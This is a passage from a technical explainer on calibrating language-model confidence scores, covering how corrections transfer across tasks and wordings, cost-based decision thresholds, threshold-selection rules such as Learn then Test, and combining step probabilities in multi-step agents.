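| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 new answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

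The corrected token probability did very well on questions from the same dataset. But when the correction was fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, it worsened the token probability's ECE from 0.101 to 0.140 and its Brier score from 0.127 to 0.153. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the datasets, so a correction fitted closely to one does not suit the other.

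Changing the language harmed calibration less. The researchers split eight languages into two groups in four different ways, such as Romance languages and the rest. For each split, they fitted the corrections on one group and tested them on the other, then swapped the groups. Both corrections still beat the raw token probabilities by a wide margin. The problems all came from one multilingual dataset, so the kind of problem stayed much the same when the language changed.

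The learned score carried over better than the corrected token probability in every case, but on new mathematics problems it was only slightly better than raw token probabilities. Asking each new question 100 more times and counting the matching answers gave almost the same ECE on familiar and unfamiliar data. This method has no fitted map that must carry over to new data, but 100 extra queries per question is far too many for most programs.

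### An audit of corrections for LLM judges

Companies also use language models as judges, which give the probability that another model's answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted to a judge's scores on one task works on another. They used thirteen judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and writing code, with 40 answers per task. For each judge and every ordered pair of tasks, they fitted corrections on 24 answers from the first task and tested them on 24 answers from the second. They repeated the experiment for eight judges with answers written by a different model, making 1,176 transfers in all.

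The table covers the main 448 transfers, which used eight small judges. The uncorrected scores had an average Brier score of 0.414.

| Correction | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
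| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

A correction fitted to sixteen labels from the new task did slightly better on average than one fitted to labels from all seven other tasks, and it harmed about half as many transfers. But even the best correction only reduced the average Brier score to about 0.243, slightly below the 0.25 that a judge would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Much of the gain may come from moving overconfident scores towards 0.5, which a high temperature does on any task.

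This would also explain why Platt scaling carries over less well to a new task. With 24 labels, a fifth of the fits had a slope close to zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same probability, equal to the accuracy on the old task. If 10% of answers were right on the old task and 60% are right on the new one, predicting 0.10 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.49 on the new task, almost twice the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for every answer.

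Stronger judges gained less from corrections fitted on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks made the score worse by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount and made no transfer worse. This result comes from only one judge, but four mid-sized judges showed the same pattern, and Platt scaling from another task made more than half of their transfers worse.

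### What a gap in accuracy can prove

A correction from the old task can fail on the new one even when the share of right answers is the same on both, so a team can't rely on that match to skip relabelling. Afrin and Shihab call the difference in the share of right answers the accuracy gap. In their experiment, this is the share of judged answers that are correct, which is the base rate for the judge. They give an example in which the gap is zero. Suppose a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and these scores are calibrated on the old task, so half of all answers are right. On the new task the two scores are just as common, but answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Half the answers are still right, but each score differs by 0.50 from the share of answers with that score that are right.

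A large gap can prove that a correction has failed, but only if the scores have not moved with it. Calibration error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If the two were equal on the old task, then

error on the new task ≥ change in accuracy − change in average confidence,

with both changes taken as absolute values. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the error is at least 0.25. If both fall by 30 points, the lower limit is zero, and the error could be anything from nothing to very large.

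In the main experiment, the correlation between the gap and the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the other model, the correlation was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab also turned the inequality into a formal test that allows for sampling error. In simulations with 1,024 labels per task, the test detected only 13% of the transfers with a calibration error above 0.10, and with 256 or fewer it detected none. Measuring the gap requires labels from the new task, and a team would do better to use those labels to fit a new temperature.

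Without further assumptions, unlabelled data from a new task can't determine how often a model's answers are right. Suppose the task consists of one input, repeated many times, and the model's answer is right either 25% or 75% of the time. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method that relies on them must return the same probability, which will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

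### Importance weighting

Importance weighting avoids this problem by assuming that the shift is purely a covariate shift. It reuses the old labelled cases but counts each in proportion to how much more common that kind of input has become:

weight of x = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

In the earlier example of the advertising campaign, regular customers' share of the messages scored at 0.7 fell from 50% to 20%, and first-time customers' share rose from 50% to 80%. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for regular customers and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for first-time customers. The component was right 90% of the time for regular customers and 50% for first-time customers, so its weighted accuracy on the old labels is

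0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.58.

This equals its accuracy after the campaign, and the shop has found it without labelling any new messages. Platt scaling fitted to the weighted examples would therefore lower 0.7 to about 0.58.

The method assumes that the chance of each answer for a given input has not changed. It also requires the old data to include every kind of input that now occurs, since no weight can make up for a missing group. The weights must also be accurate. The usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input three-to-one odds of being new, the input's weight is 3. Uneven weights also reduce how much information the old data provides. With the weights above, 100 old messages provide about as much as 74 equally weighted ones.

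Afrin and Shihab first checked their version of the method on several kinds of simulated shift. In one covariate shift, where the best Platt correction depended strongly on the mix of scores, weighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as low as with the true weights. Another shift changed the chance of a right answer at each score, which violated the method's first assumption, and even the true weights did not help.

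On the real tasks, weighting left the Brier score unchanged at 0.362. The classifier, which used word frequencies in the questions, could nearly always tell the two tasks apart, because mathematics problems and requests to summarise a conversation use very different words. With almost no overlap between the tasks, and with large weights capped, the weights came out nearly equal. The lack of overlap is enough to explain the failure, so the result does not prove that the chance of a right answer had changed. Weighting is better suited to a changed mix of familiar cases than to a new task.

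The EM correction for base rates did worse. It helped when Afrin and Shihab simulated a pure base-rate shift, but on the real tasks it raised the average Brier score by 0.023 and made 49% of transfers worse.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question changes the model's input but not the right answer, so it amounts to a covariate shift. An exact model would give the same probabilities for both wordings.

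*TypedBench* tested the effect of wording with its ticket-priority question. The rule gives a ticket 0 to 2 points for urgency, adds one if the customer is angry and one if the customer is on the gold or enterprise tier, and caps the total at 4. The standard wording gives the rule in numbered steps. Five paraphrases state it differently, for example by telling the model to start with the urgency and then add the other points. On the same 500 tickets, Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on the wording.

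Jev was the most accurate of the typed decision models on this question and also the most sensitive to its wording. Accuracy varied across wordings by 12 to 18 points for Kev, a family of open decision models, and by 7 and 15 points for two versions of Laya, which did little better than always giving the most common priority. A small classifier trained on this one task scored 100% on every wording. It takes only the ticket as input, so the question's wording can't affect it, but it would need retraining if the rule changed.

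Jev's accuracy falls by 24 points between the two extreme wordings, so its average confidence would have to fall by the same amount for it to be calibrated under both. *TypedBench* plots confidence against accuracy only for the standard wording, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Either way, until someone tests it, there is no evidence that a correction fitted with one wording works for another.

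The benchmark's designers wrote a few wordings to mislead, and these lowered Jev's accuracy on ticket priority more than neutral paraphrases did. One stated the rule correctly but added that most tickets are routine and that 1 is the typical answer. Reversing a question can also cause errors, even when the new wording isn't meant to mislead. Jev was right 99% of the time when asked whether an email was phishing, and equally often when asked whether it was legitimate and "NOT a phishing or social-engineering attack". When asked whether it was safe to treat the message as genuine, it was right 76% of the time. The probabilities of "yes" to this last question and to the original should sum to one, but their sum was off by 0.23 on average.

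Different questions also need different corrections, even with the same model and the same texts. The English version of Laya needed a temperature of 5.04 on ticket priority, where it was far too confident, and 0.71 on naming the type of attack in an email, where it was not confident enough. Jev was underconfident throughout the main test but overconfident when sorting messages into harmless requests, harmful requests and two kinds of attack on an AI assistant. A single temperature for either model would make some of its answers worse. The shop should therefore fit a correction for each question, store it with the exact wording, and check it again on labelled messages whenever someone edits that wording.

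## Turning a probability into an action with a threshold

Even with a well-corrected probability, the shop still needs a cutoff for acting on it. Its gates accept a "yes" at 0.85, but nobody derived that number. The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose that a single component returns the probability p that a refund is due. Paying a refund that isn't due costs the shop 9 units, withholding one that is due costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. Paying then has an expected cost of 9(1 − p), and withholding has an expected cost of p. Paying is at least as cheap when 9(1 − p) ≤ p, which means p ≥ 0.9. In general, if acting wrongly costs a and withholding wrongly costs b, the rule is

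act when p ≥ a / (a + b).

The right threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs of the two errors. The shop's threshold of 0.85 would be right if a wrong payment cost about 5.7 times as much as a wrongly withheld one. The threshold can be low. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so carrying the umbrella minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

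The formula changes if withholding has a cost even when it is the right decision. For example, reviewing a case takes an employee the same time whether or not the refund is due. If every review costs r and always reaches the right answer, the expected cost of acting is no higher than that of a review when a(1 − p) ≤ r, so the threshold is 1 − r/a. Brom uses this version. With a = 9 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.89, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a ratio of 10 to 1. If reviewers also make mistakes, a fixed cost per review is too simple. Simeone mentions counting the payoff of the reviewer's final decision instead.

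### What calibration guarantees at a threshold

A refund is due in 95% of the cases that a calibrated component scores at 0.95, so refunding all of them costs an average of 0.45 per case and refunding none costs 0.95. A policy that uses only the score must treat these cases alike, so it can't do better than refunding them all. The same reasoning applies at every other score, so following the threshold has the lowest average cost of any policy that uses only the score. Gopalan and Hu prove this for any set of actions and payoffs. They also prove the converse, that the probabilities are calibrated if trusting them is the best such policy for every decision problem.

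A policy that uses more information than the score can still do better. In an earlier example, a component scored 200 messages at 0.9. All 100 short messages asked for a refund, but only 80 of the 100 long ones did. If every request is due a refund, paying refunds for all 200 messages costs 180 units, as does withholding them all. Paying refunds only for the short messages costs 80.

A component's scores also stay calibrated among the cases a gate accepts, provided that the gate uses only those scores. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 accepts or rejects all cases with the same score together, so 95% of the accepted cases at 0.95 are still right. This argument fails if the gate uses anything else, such as another component's score. The overall accuracy of the accepted cases equals their average probability, which is usually well above the threshold. Suppose the gate accepts 300 cases at 0.99,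 160 at 0.95 and 40 at 0.90. Of these 500 cases, 297 + 152 + 36 = 485 are right, or 97%.

A cost threshold is therefore different from a target for average accuracy. If the shop wanted 95% of its automatic payments to be right, it could also accept 80 cases at 0.85, because the other 500 are accurate enough to keep the overall rate at 95.3% (553 of 580). But 12 of those 80 payments would be wrong and would cost 108 units, while withholding all 80 would cost 68, so the shop should not pay them automatically.

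### A small calibration error in the wrong place

Suppose a component is perfectly calibrated except on the 2% of its traffic that arrives in an unfamiliar format. It gives these cases, and no others, a score of 0.92, but a refund is due in only 42% of them. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, which would count as excellent on most tests. But 0.92 is above the threshold of 0.9, so the program pays the refund. Paying costs an average of 9 × 0.58 = 5.22 units per case, compared with 0.42 for withholding. Over 10,000 messages, there are 200 such cases, and paying them costs the shop 960 units more than withholding would.

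A much larger calibration error can leave the action unchanged. If a component assigned every case a probability of 0.60 and refunds were due in 80% of them, its ECE would be 0.20, but the program would withhold payment at either probability. Miscalibration leads to a wrong action only when the stated probability and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

*Calibration decision loss* is the largest average loss that trusting the probabilities can cause in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. The loss is measured against the best rule for turning the same probabilities into actions. Dividing the shop's costs by 9 puts them in this range, and its average loss is then about 0.0107 per case. The calibration decision loss is 0.0109, so the shop's problem is almost the worst one for this error.

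Gopalan and Hu show that

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE,

and that both limits are about as tight as possible. With an ECE of 0.01, the loss can be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.02. To see the upper end, suppose a model always says 0.50 and the true frequency is 0.51. Someone who earns 1 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one sees no reason to prefer "yes", and if they choose "no" they lose 0.02 on every case. To see the lower end, suppose the scores are spread evenly and each is 0.01 too high. Any single threshold then leads to the wrong action only for the 1% or so of cases just above it, and those cases lose about 0.01 each.

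*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimating calibration decision loss from a finite sample requires restricting the rules that compete with trusting the probabilities. Estimation becomes possible if those rules may only replace probabilities with others in the same order. Isotonic regression searches among exactly these replacements. The paper also proves that, with enough data, the single correction it finds does nearly as well on every bounded decision problem as the best such replacement for that problem.

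*Decision calibration* requires the average loss predicted from the probabilities to match the average loss incurred, for a stated set of decision problems. With one threshold, this holds if the average probability on each side of the threshold equals the share of true cases there. Gopalan and colleagues call this guarantee "no surprises", as distinct from "no regrets", their name for the absence of decision loss.

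A model's scores can predict the total cost accurately without leading to the best actions, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the shop pays 100 cases scored at 0.92, of which 84 are right, and 200 scored at 0.95, of which 198 are right. The scores predict 282 right payments out of 300, which is the actual number, so the cost equals the expected 162 units. Yet withholding payment in the 100 cases at 0.92 would have saved 60 units. Now suppose every accepted case has a score of 0.99 and 93% are right. Paying is still the better action, but each payment costs 0.63 units on average instead of the expected 0.09, so a budget based on the scores would be far too small.

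### When trusting the probabilities costs more

*TypedBench* measured the effect of choosing actions by expected penalty on real model output. Its main test used 500 support tickets, each with a correct priority from 0 to 4. The penalty was 2 units for each level a priority was set too low and 1 unit for each level it was set too high. One policy took the model's most likely level, and the other chose the level with the lowest expected penalty.

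The losses also imply a threshold. Raising the priority by one level reduces the loss by 2 units if the true level is higher and increases it by 1 if it isn't, so raising it lowers the expected loss when the probability of a higher level exceeds one third. If a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 and level 3 a probability of 0.40, the expected loss is 0.8 for choosing level 2 and 0.6 for choosing level 3. The program therefore chooses level 3, although level 2 is more likely.

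The table shows the cost per 10,000 decisions. A positive saving means using the full list of probabilities cost less than taking the top answer.

| Model | Top answer | Lowest expected cost | Saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 1,080 | 2,300 | −1,220 | −2,040 to −600 |
| Kev-9B | 4,780 | 7,960 | −3,180 | −3,800 to −2,530 |
| Kev-4B | 8,980 | 5,000 | +3,980 | +2,140 to +5,780 |
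| Kev-0.8B | 13,580 | 9,860 | +3,720 | +1,120 to +6,300 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 11,924 | 10,802 | +1,122 | −410 to +2,510 |
| Laya, English version | 12,740 | 11,840 | +900 | −380 to +2,580 |

For Jev, acting on the probabilities more than doubled the loss. The guarantee didn't apply because it requires calibration, and Jev was underconfident on this question. If, for example, Jev gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 but is right 90% of the time, moving the ticket to level 3 raises the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.9. Most of the tickets that the policy moved already had the right priority. The increase was larger when the losses for the two kinds of error were more unequal. When the loss per level was 20 times as large for a priority that was too low as for one that was too high, acting on Jev's probabilities led to 6.5 times the loss of taking its top answer.

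The weaker Kev models were also underconfident, but many of their top answers were wrong, so moving towards the safer choice helped more often than it hurt.

On phishing, the penalty was 20 units for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging an email was 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a phishing probability above that threshold, and the program flagged 498 of 500 emails. The penalty was 4,820 units per 10,000 decisions, compared with 3,200 for following Jev's top answer and 4,860 for flagging everything. The difference between the threshold and top-answer policies is not statistically clear, and on 3,000 new emails the loss came from a single template.

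Brom tested the version of the formula in which every review has a cost. He used MASSIVE, a public collection of voice-assistant requests translated into many languages, and each model chose among five possible meanings of a request. A wrong automatic action cost as much as ten reviews, so the threshold was 0.9. On Portuguese requests, Jev's average cost was 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 from a threshold that Brom chose to minimise cost on other labelled requests. The multilingual version of Laya's average cost was 0.99, hardly better than sending every request to a reviewer, and temperature scaling reduced this to 0.79.

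The formula is less reliable at higher stakes because the threshold moves to a range where data are scarce. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the same version of Laya had a decision loss of 1.28 even after temperature scaling, which is higher than the loss from reviewing every request. Fitting the threshold to the calibration sample can do worse than using the formula. For a version of Laya fine-tuned on Portuguese requests, the formula gave a loss of 0.59 at this ratio, while the threshold with the lowest loss on the calibration sample gave 0.90 on new requests. That fitted threshold depended on only a handful of errors.

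### Why a threshold that looked good disappoints

If the costs are unknown or disputed, a team may instead set an accuracy target, such as 99% right among the accepted answers. It then looks for the lowest threshold that meets the target on a labelled sample, since a lower threshold accepts more answers. This approach uses only the ranking of answers by confidence, so it doesn't require calibrated probabilities, and temperature scaling made little difference to most of Brom's results.

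Sample accuracy varies by chance. Suppose the answers accepted by a threshold have a true accuracy of 98.5%, and a sample contains 200 of them. On average, three will be wrong, but in 42% of samples two or fewer will be wrong, and the threshold will appear to meet the 99% target. Larger samples reduce this variation, but even with 500 accepted answers and a true accuracy of 99%, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points.

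Searching for a threshold makes the problem worse, because a program that tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes tends to stop where the sample happened to contain few errors. If accuracy falls steadily as the gate accepts more cases, true accuracy at the chosen threshold is usually close to the target but falls below it about half the time. Brom calls this method the point rule because it uses a single estimate of accuracy and makes no allowance for sampling error.

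### Learn then Test and the Beta lower-bound rule

*Learn then Test*, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, requires stronger evidence before it accepts a threshold. For a gate, it works as follows:

1. Before looking at the labels, fix the target accuracy, the acceptable chance of failure (usually 5%) and a list of thresholds.
2. Start with the highest threshold. Count the sample answers that it accepts and how many of them are right.
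3. Calculate the probability of at least that many right answers if the true accuracy were exactly the target. The threshold passes if this probability, the p-value, is at most 5%.
4. Move to the next lower threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Step 4 skips thresholds that accept too few answers to pass even if all of those answers are correct. With a target of 99%, a threshold must accept at least 299 answers to pass if none are wrong, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. If one is wrong, it must accept at least 473.

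The threshold that Learn then Test selects meets the target with probability at least 95% over the choice of sample. The procedure needs no further correction for trying several thresholds because their order is fixed. It can select a threshold that misses the target only after passing the highest such threshold, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

The *Beta lower-bound rule* takes a Bayesian approach. Before seeing the sample, it treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If c of n accepted answers are right, the updated distribution of the accuracy is

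Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1).

A threshold qualifies if at least 95% of this distribution lies above the target. The rule checks every threshold and selects the lowest one that qualifies, even if a higher one does not.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 labelled answers and a target of 99%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Sample accuracy | P-value in Learn then Test | Share of Beta distribution below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
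| 0.99 | 320 | 0 | 100% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.97 | 480 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 3 | 99.5% | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 3 | 99.6% | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| 0.80 | 950 | 9 | 99.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The point rule chooses 0.80 because the observed accuracy, 99.1%, is above the target. But a gate whose true accuracy is exactly 99% would score at least 99.1% in about half of all samples. Learn then Test chooses 0.97, because 0.99 and 0.97 pass its test and it stops when 0.95 fails. The Beta rule chooses 0.90, where the 200 additional answers were all correct and brought the evidence back above the required level.

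The last two columns are nearly equal, so the two methods differ mainly in how they search. The Beta rule continues past a failure, which lets it accept 320 more answers here but also gives an inaccurate threshold more chances to pass by luck. Its 95% refers to the distribution at a single threshold, so it does not guarantee that the selected threshold will meet the target in 95% of samples.

### Three rules in 190 evaluations

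Brom compared the rules in 190 evaluations with different models, data and accuracy targets. In each one, he treated a set of labelled questions as the whole population. He drew a calibration sample from it, used each rule to choose a threshold, and checked the accuracy of the accepted answers over the full set. He repeated this 2,000 to 10,000 times. A rule failed an evaluation if its threshold missed the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

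The point rule failed 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed none. The Beta rule failed one, and six of its results were too close to classify as a pass or a failure.

| Model | Evaluations | Target missed: point rule | Beta rule | Learn then Test | Accepted per 1,000: point rule | Beta rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 659 | 494 | 478 |
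| Laya as released | 82 | 47.7% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 277 | 162 | 89 |
| Laya fine-tuned | 90 | 32.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 737 | 686 | 652 |

The stricter rules achieve this partly by accepting fewer answers. If no threshold qualifies, the gate accepts nothing, and Brom counts that as meeting the target. With Laya as released, Learn then Test accepted only 89 answers per 1,000, so its perfect record there is less useful than it appears.

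Rounding makes this worse for Jev. On 1,000 Portuguese requests, Jev gave its chosen answer a probability of exactly 1.00 in 728 cases, and 4 of these answers were wrong. No threshold can be stricter than 1.00, and 4 errors in 728 answers give a p-value of about 0.15 for a target of 99%. When Brom split the data at random, the Beta rule often found no qualifying threshold for Jev. For each wrong action it prevented, the Beta rule required 78 to 92 more reviews than the point rule, so using it for Jev made sense only if preventing a wrong action was worth more than that many reviews. For the fine-tuned Laya, it required about 14 more.

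Separate thresholds for each answer need far more labels. With 59 possible meanings, each had about 17 examples in the calibration sample. Separate point-rule thresholds missed a 99% target in 34% to 85% of the random splits, and separate Beta thresholds at that target accepted nothing.

A gate also can't select accurate answers if the model doesn't produce them. On LIAR2, a set of political claims that fact-checkers rated on six levels, Jev was right on only 45% of its 20 most confident answers. At a target of 90%, none of the three rules accepted any answers. A different threshold could not make that target achievable, but better information about each claim or a less detailed question might. When Brom reduced the six levels to two, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers were right.

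### When the accepted cases change

Learn then Test's guarantee applies only to cases from the same population as the calibration sample. To see how much this matters, Brom applied thresholds chosen on his original samples to about 3,000 new MASSIVE requests in each of two languages. Even Learn then Test missed its target too often in two of six tests. The fine-tuned Laya's overall accuracy was only one percentage point lower on the new requests, but its thresholds for a 99% target missed that target in 30% of the samples.

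Language had a larger effect. Brom chose thresholds for Jev on English requests with a target of 95%, then applied them to a separate set of requests in 51 other language versions. The target held in only 8 of the 51, whichever rule Brom used to choose the threshold. Jev's ECE was at most 0.030 in all 51, so the gate could miss its target in a new language even when calibration error was low.

The gate missed its target in some languages because its margin in English was small. It accepted more than 99% of the English requests, and 96.2% of Jev's accepted answers were right, only 1.2 points above the target. The gate met the target in every language where Jev lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy and missed it in every language where the loss was greater. A team can calculate this margin before deployment to see how much accuracy the accepted cases can lose before the gate misses its target.

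Ordinary typing errors can also use up the margin. Brom altered requests by adding typing errors to 10% of the words, swapping neighbouring words, and removing capitals, punctuation and accents. He then applied thresholds set on clean text using the Beta rule.

| Model and language | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy on altered text | 95% target missed, clean | 95% target missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
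| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

Learn then Test did no better on altered text. Its allowance for sampling error doesn't cover a change in the data, so the calibration sample has to contain the same kinds of noise as the traffic. Training Laya on noisy examples also recovered about half the accuracy lost on altered Portuguese text, with no measurable loss on clean text.

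If the data keep changing, the team can choose a new threshold at regular intervals. Brom tested this on simulated streams of 9,000 requests with a target of 95%. In some streams, topics missing from the original training data appeared partway through. In others, two pairs of request types swapped labels. With the original model and threshold, accuracy among accepted answers fell below the target in 94% of the 500-request periods after new topics appeared and 96% of those after labels were swapped. Retraining the model every 3,000 requests reduced these figures to 83% and 62%. Keeping the original model but rerunning Learn then Test every period lowered them further, to 37% and 21%, and had the lowest total cost. But it needed labels for 302 of every 1,000 requests in the streams with new topics and 572 in those with swapped labels.

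## Combining several calibrated judgements into one probability

The shop's threshold of 0.9 applies to the probability that a refund is due. The shop's code has to calculate that probability by combining the request component's probability that the customer wants a refund with the policy component's probability that the claim meets the policy.

### When both must be true

Suppose each component gives 0.9 to the same 100 messages and is correct on 90 of them. (This assumes a component stays calibrated on messages another component has selected, which it may not.) Ten of the messages don't ask for a refund, and ten make a claim that fails the policy. If the same ten messages have both faults, 90 refunds are due. If no message has both, 20 messages are faulty and 80 refunds are due. If the faults are independent, about one message has both, and 81 refunds are due, which matches the product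 0.9 × 0.9.

Both components are calibrated in all three cases, so calibration alone can't tell the shop which case it faces. For any two probabilities, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The exact figure depends on the correlation ρ between the two facts, each coded 1 if true and 0 if not:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judgements each have a 0.9 probability of being correct, the probability that both are correct is 0.81 plus 0.09 times their correlation. This gives 0.855 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.90 for a correlation of 1. The lowest possible correlation is about −0.11, which gives 0.80.

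Sometimes the limits are enough to make a decision. If both components gave 0.96, the chance that both facts are true would be at least 0.92, and the shop could pay without knowing the correlation. At 0.9 each, the chance is at most 0.9, so paying can at best break even. Two gates at 0.85 can let through refunds with only a 70% chance of being due.

The range between the limits widens quickly as the number of judgements grows. For ten judgements at 0.9, the product is 0.35, but the chance that all ten are right can be anything from 0, if each fails on a different tenth of the cases, to 0.9, if all ten fail on the same cases. More accurate judgements narrow the range. Ten judgements at 0.99 have a product of 0.904 and a range from 0.90 to 0.99.

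With three or more judgements, the individual probabilities and the correlation between every pair don't determine the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose each of two steps succeeds when its own fair coin lands heads. If a third step succeeds when the coins differ, all three can never succeed, but if it succeeds when the coins match, all three succeed a quarter of the time. In both versions each step succeeds half the time and no two steps are correlated, so multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8 either way.

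A program may also act if *either* of two facts is true, for example by sending a message to an employee if it mentions an injury or threatens legal action. Then

P(either) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both),

so positive correlation lowers the result instead of raising it. Two warnings at 0.10 each give 0.19 if they are independent and between 0.10 and 0.20 otherwise. Ten warnings at 0.05 each give 0.40 if they are independent, with a range from 0.05 to 0.50.

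### Calibrated steps in an uncalibrated run

The same problem arises for an agent that takes many steps towards a goal, because a simple way to estimate its chance of success is to multiply its confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues use the example of a single coin to prove that this product can be wrong even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated.

Their agent takes two steps, each with a confidence of 0.5, and its run succeeds only if both steps do. In the first version, both steps succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so the confidences are calibrated, but the run also succeeds half the time, which is twice the 0.25 obtained by multiplying the confidences. In the second version, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The confidences are still calibrated and their product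 is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

Multiplication does give the exact answer if the right probabilities go into it. By the chain rule,

P(all succeed) = P(1st succeeds) × P(2nd succeeds, given that the 1st did) × P(3rd succeeds, given that the first two did) × …

This holds however the two judgements depend on each other. In the coin example, the second factor is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, so the formula correctly gives 0.5 and 0. At the shop, if 95% of genuine refund requests meet the policy, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, the same as with a correlation of 0.5. To use the formula, the shop would have to calibrate the policy component on genuine refund requests instead of on all messages.

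Lin and colleagues also work out how far each factor in the chain rule lies from the step's ordinary success rate. Let p be that ordinary rate, R the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ the correlation between this step's success and a clean record so far. Then

success rate after a clean record = p + ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R).

The last factor grows as clean records become rarer, so a weak correlation has a large effect on a long run. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.2 throughout, the chance of a clean run is 0.52, whereas multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.35.

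The sum of these differences is an upper limit on the product's error, but the limit is of little use for long runs. In Lin and colleagues' example of 20 steps with a 90% success rate, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to raise the limit above 1, the most that any two probabilities can differ.

The sign of the correlation between step failures determines whether the product of the steps' success probabilities is too high or too low. When later steps rely on earlier results, one failure tends to cause others, so failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none. The correlation is then positive, and the product underestimates the probability that every step succeeds.

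### What counts as a successful step

In the coin proof, a step succeeds if it achieves its immediate aim. Lin and colleagues point out that the result changes if a step counts as successful only when the whole run can still succeed after it. Under that definition, the first step in the second version of the coin example never succeeds, because the second step is bound to fail whenever the first achieves its aim. A confidence of 0.5 in the first step is therefore wrong, and the counterexample no longer holds. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is running, since estimating it amounts to forecasting the outcome of the run.

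Lin and colleagues conclude that the failure to multiply comes from the first definition. That seems too strong, because multiplication still fails in the first version of their example under the new definition. Both steps succeed only on heads, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is calibrated, but the product is 0.25 and the true probability that both succeed is 0.5. The new definition helps only if each confidence is also conditional on the success of the earlier steps.

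Multiplying the step probabilities also assumes that one failed step ruins the run. An agent that notices a failed search and tries another can still reach its goal. In that case, even the chain rule gives only the probability that every step succeeds, not the probability that the agent reaches its goal.

### Dependence in real runs

The product of stated confidences can be wrong because the individual confidences are wrong or because the steps depend on each other. To separate these causes, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answer chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or TriviaQA. The model answered them either in one shared context, where it could see its earlier work, or in separate contexts. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The study used 150 chains of each kind.

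| Questions | Context | Answers right | Chains right | ECE of the product | ECE of a fitted formula | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Shared | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 | 0.089 |
| Mathematics | Separate | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Trivia | Shared | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 | 0.001 |
| Trivia | Separate | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 | 0.019 |

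The model's confidence in its answers was between 0.90 and 0.98, well above its accuracy, and multiplying the confidences compounded the error. The average product was between 0.65 and 0.91, though at most 42% of chains were right.

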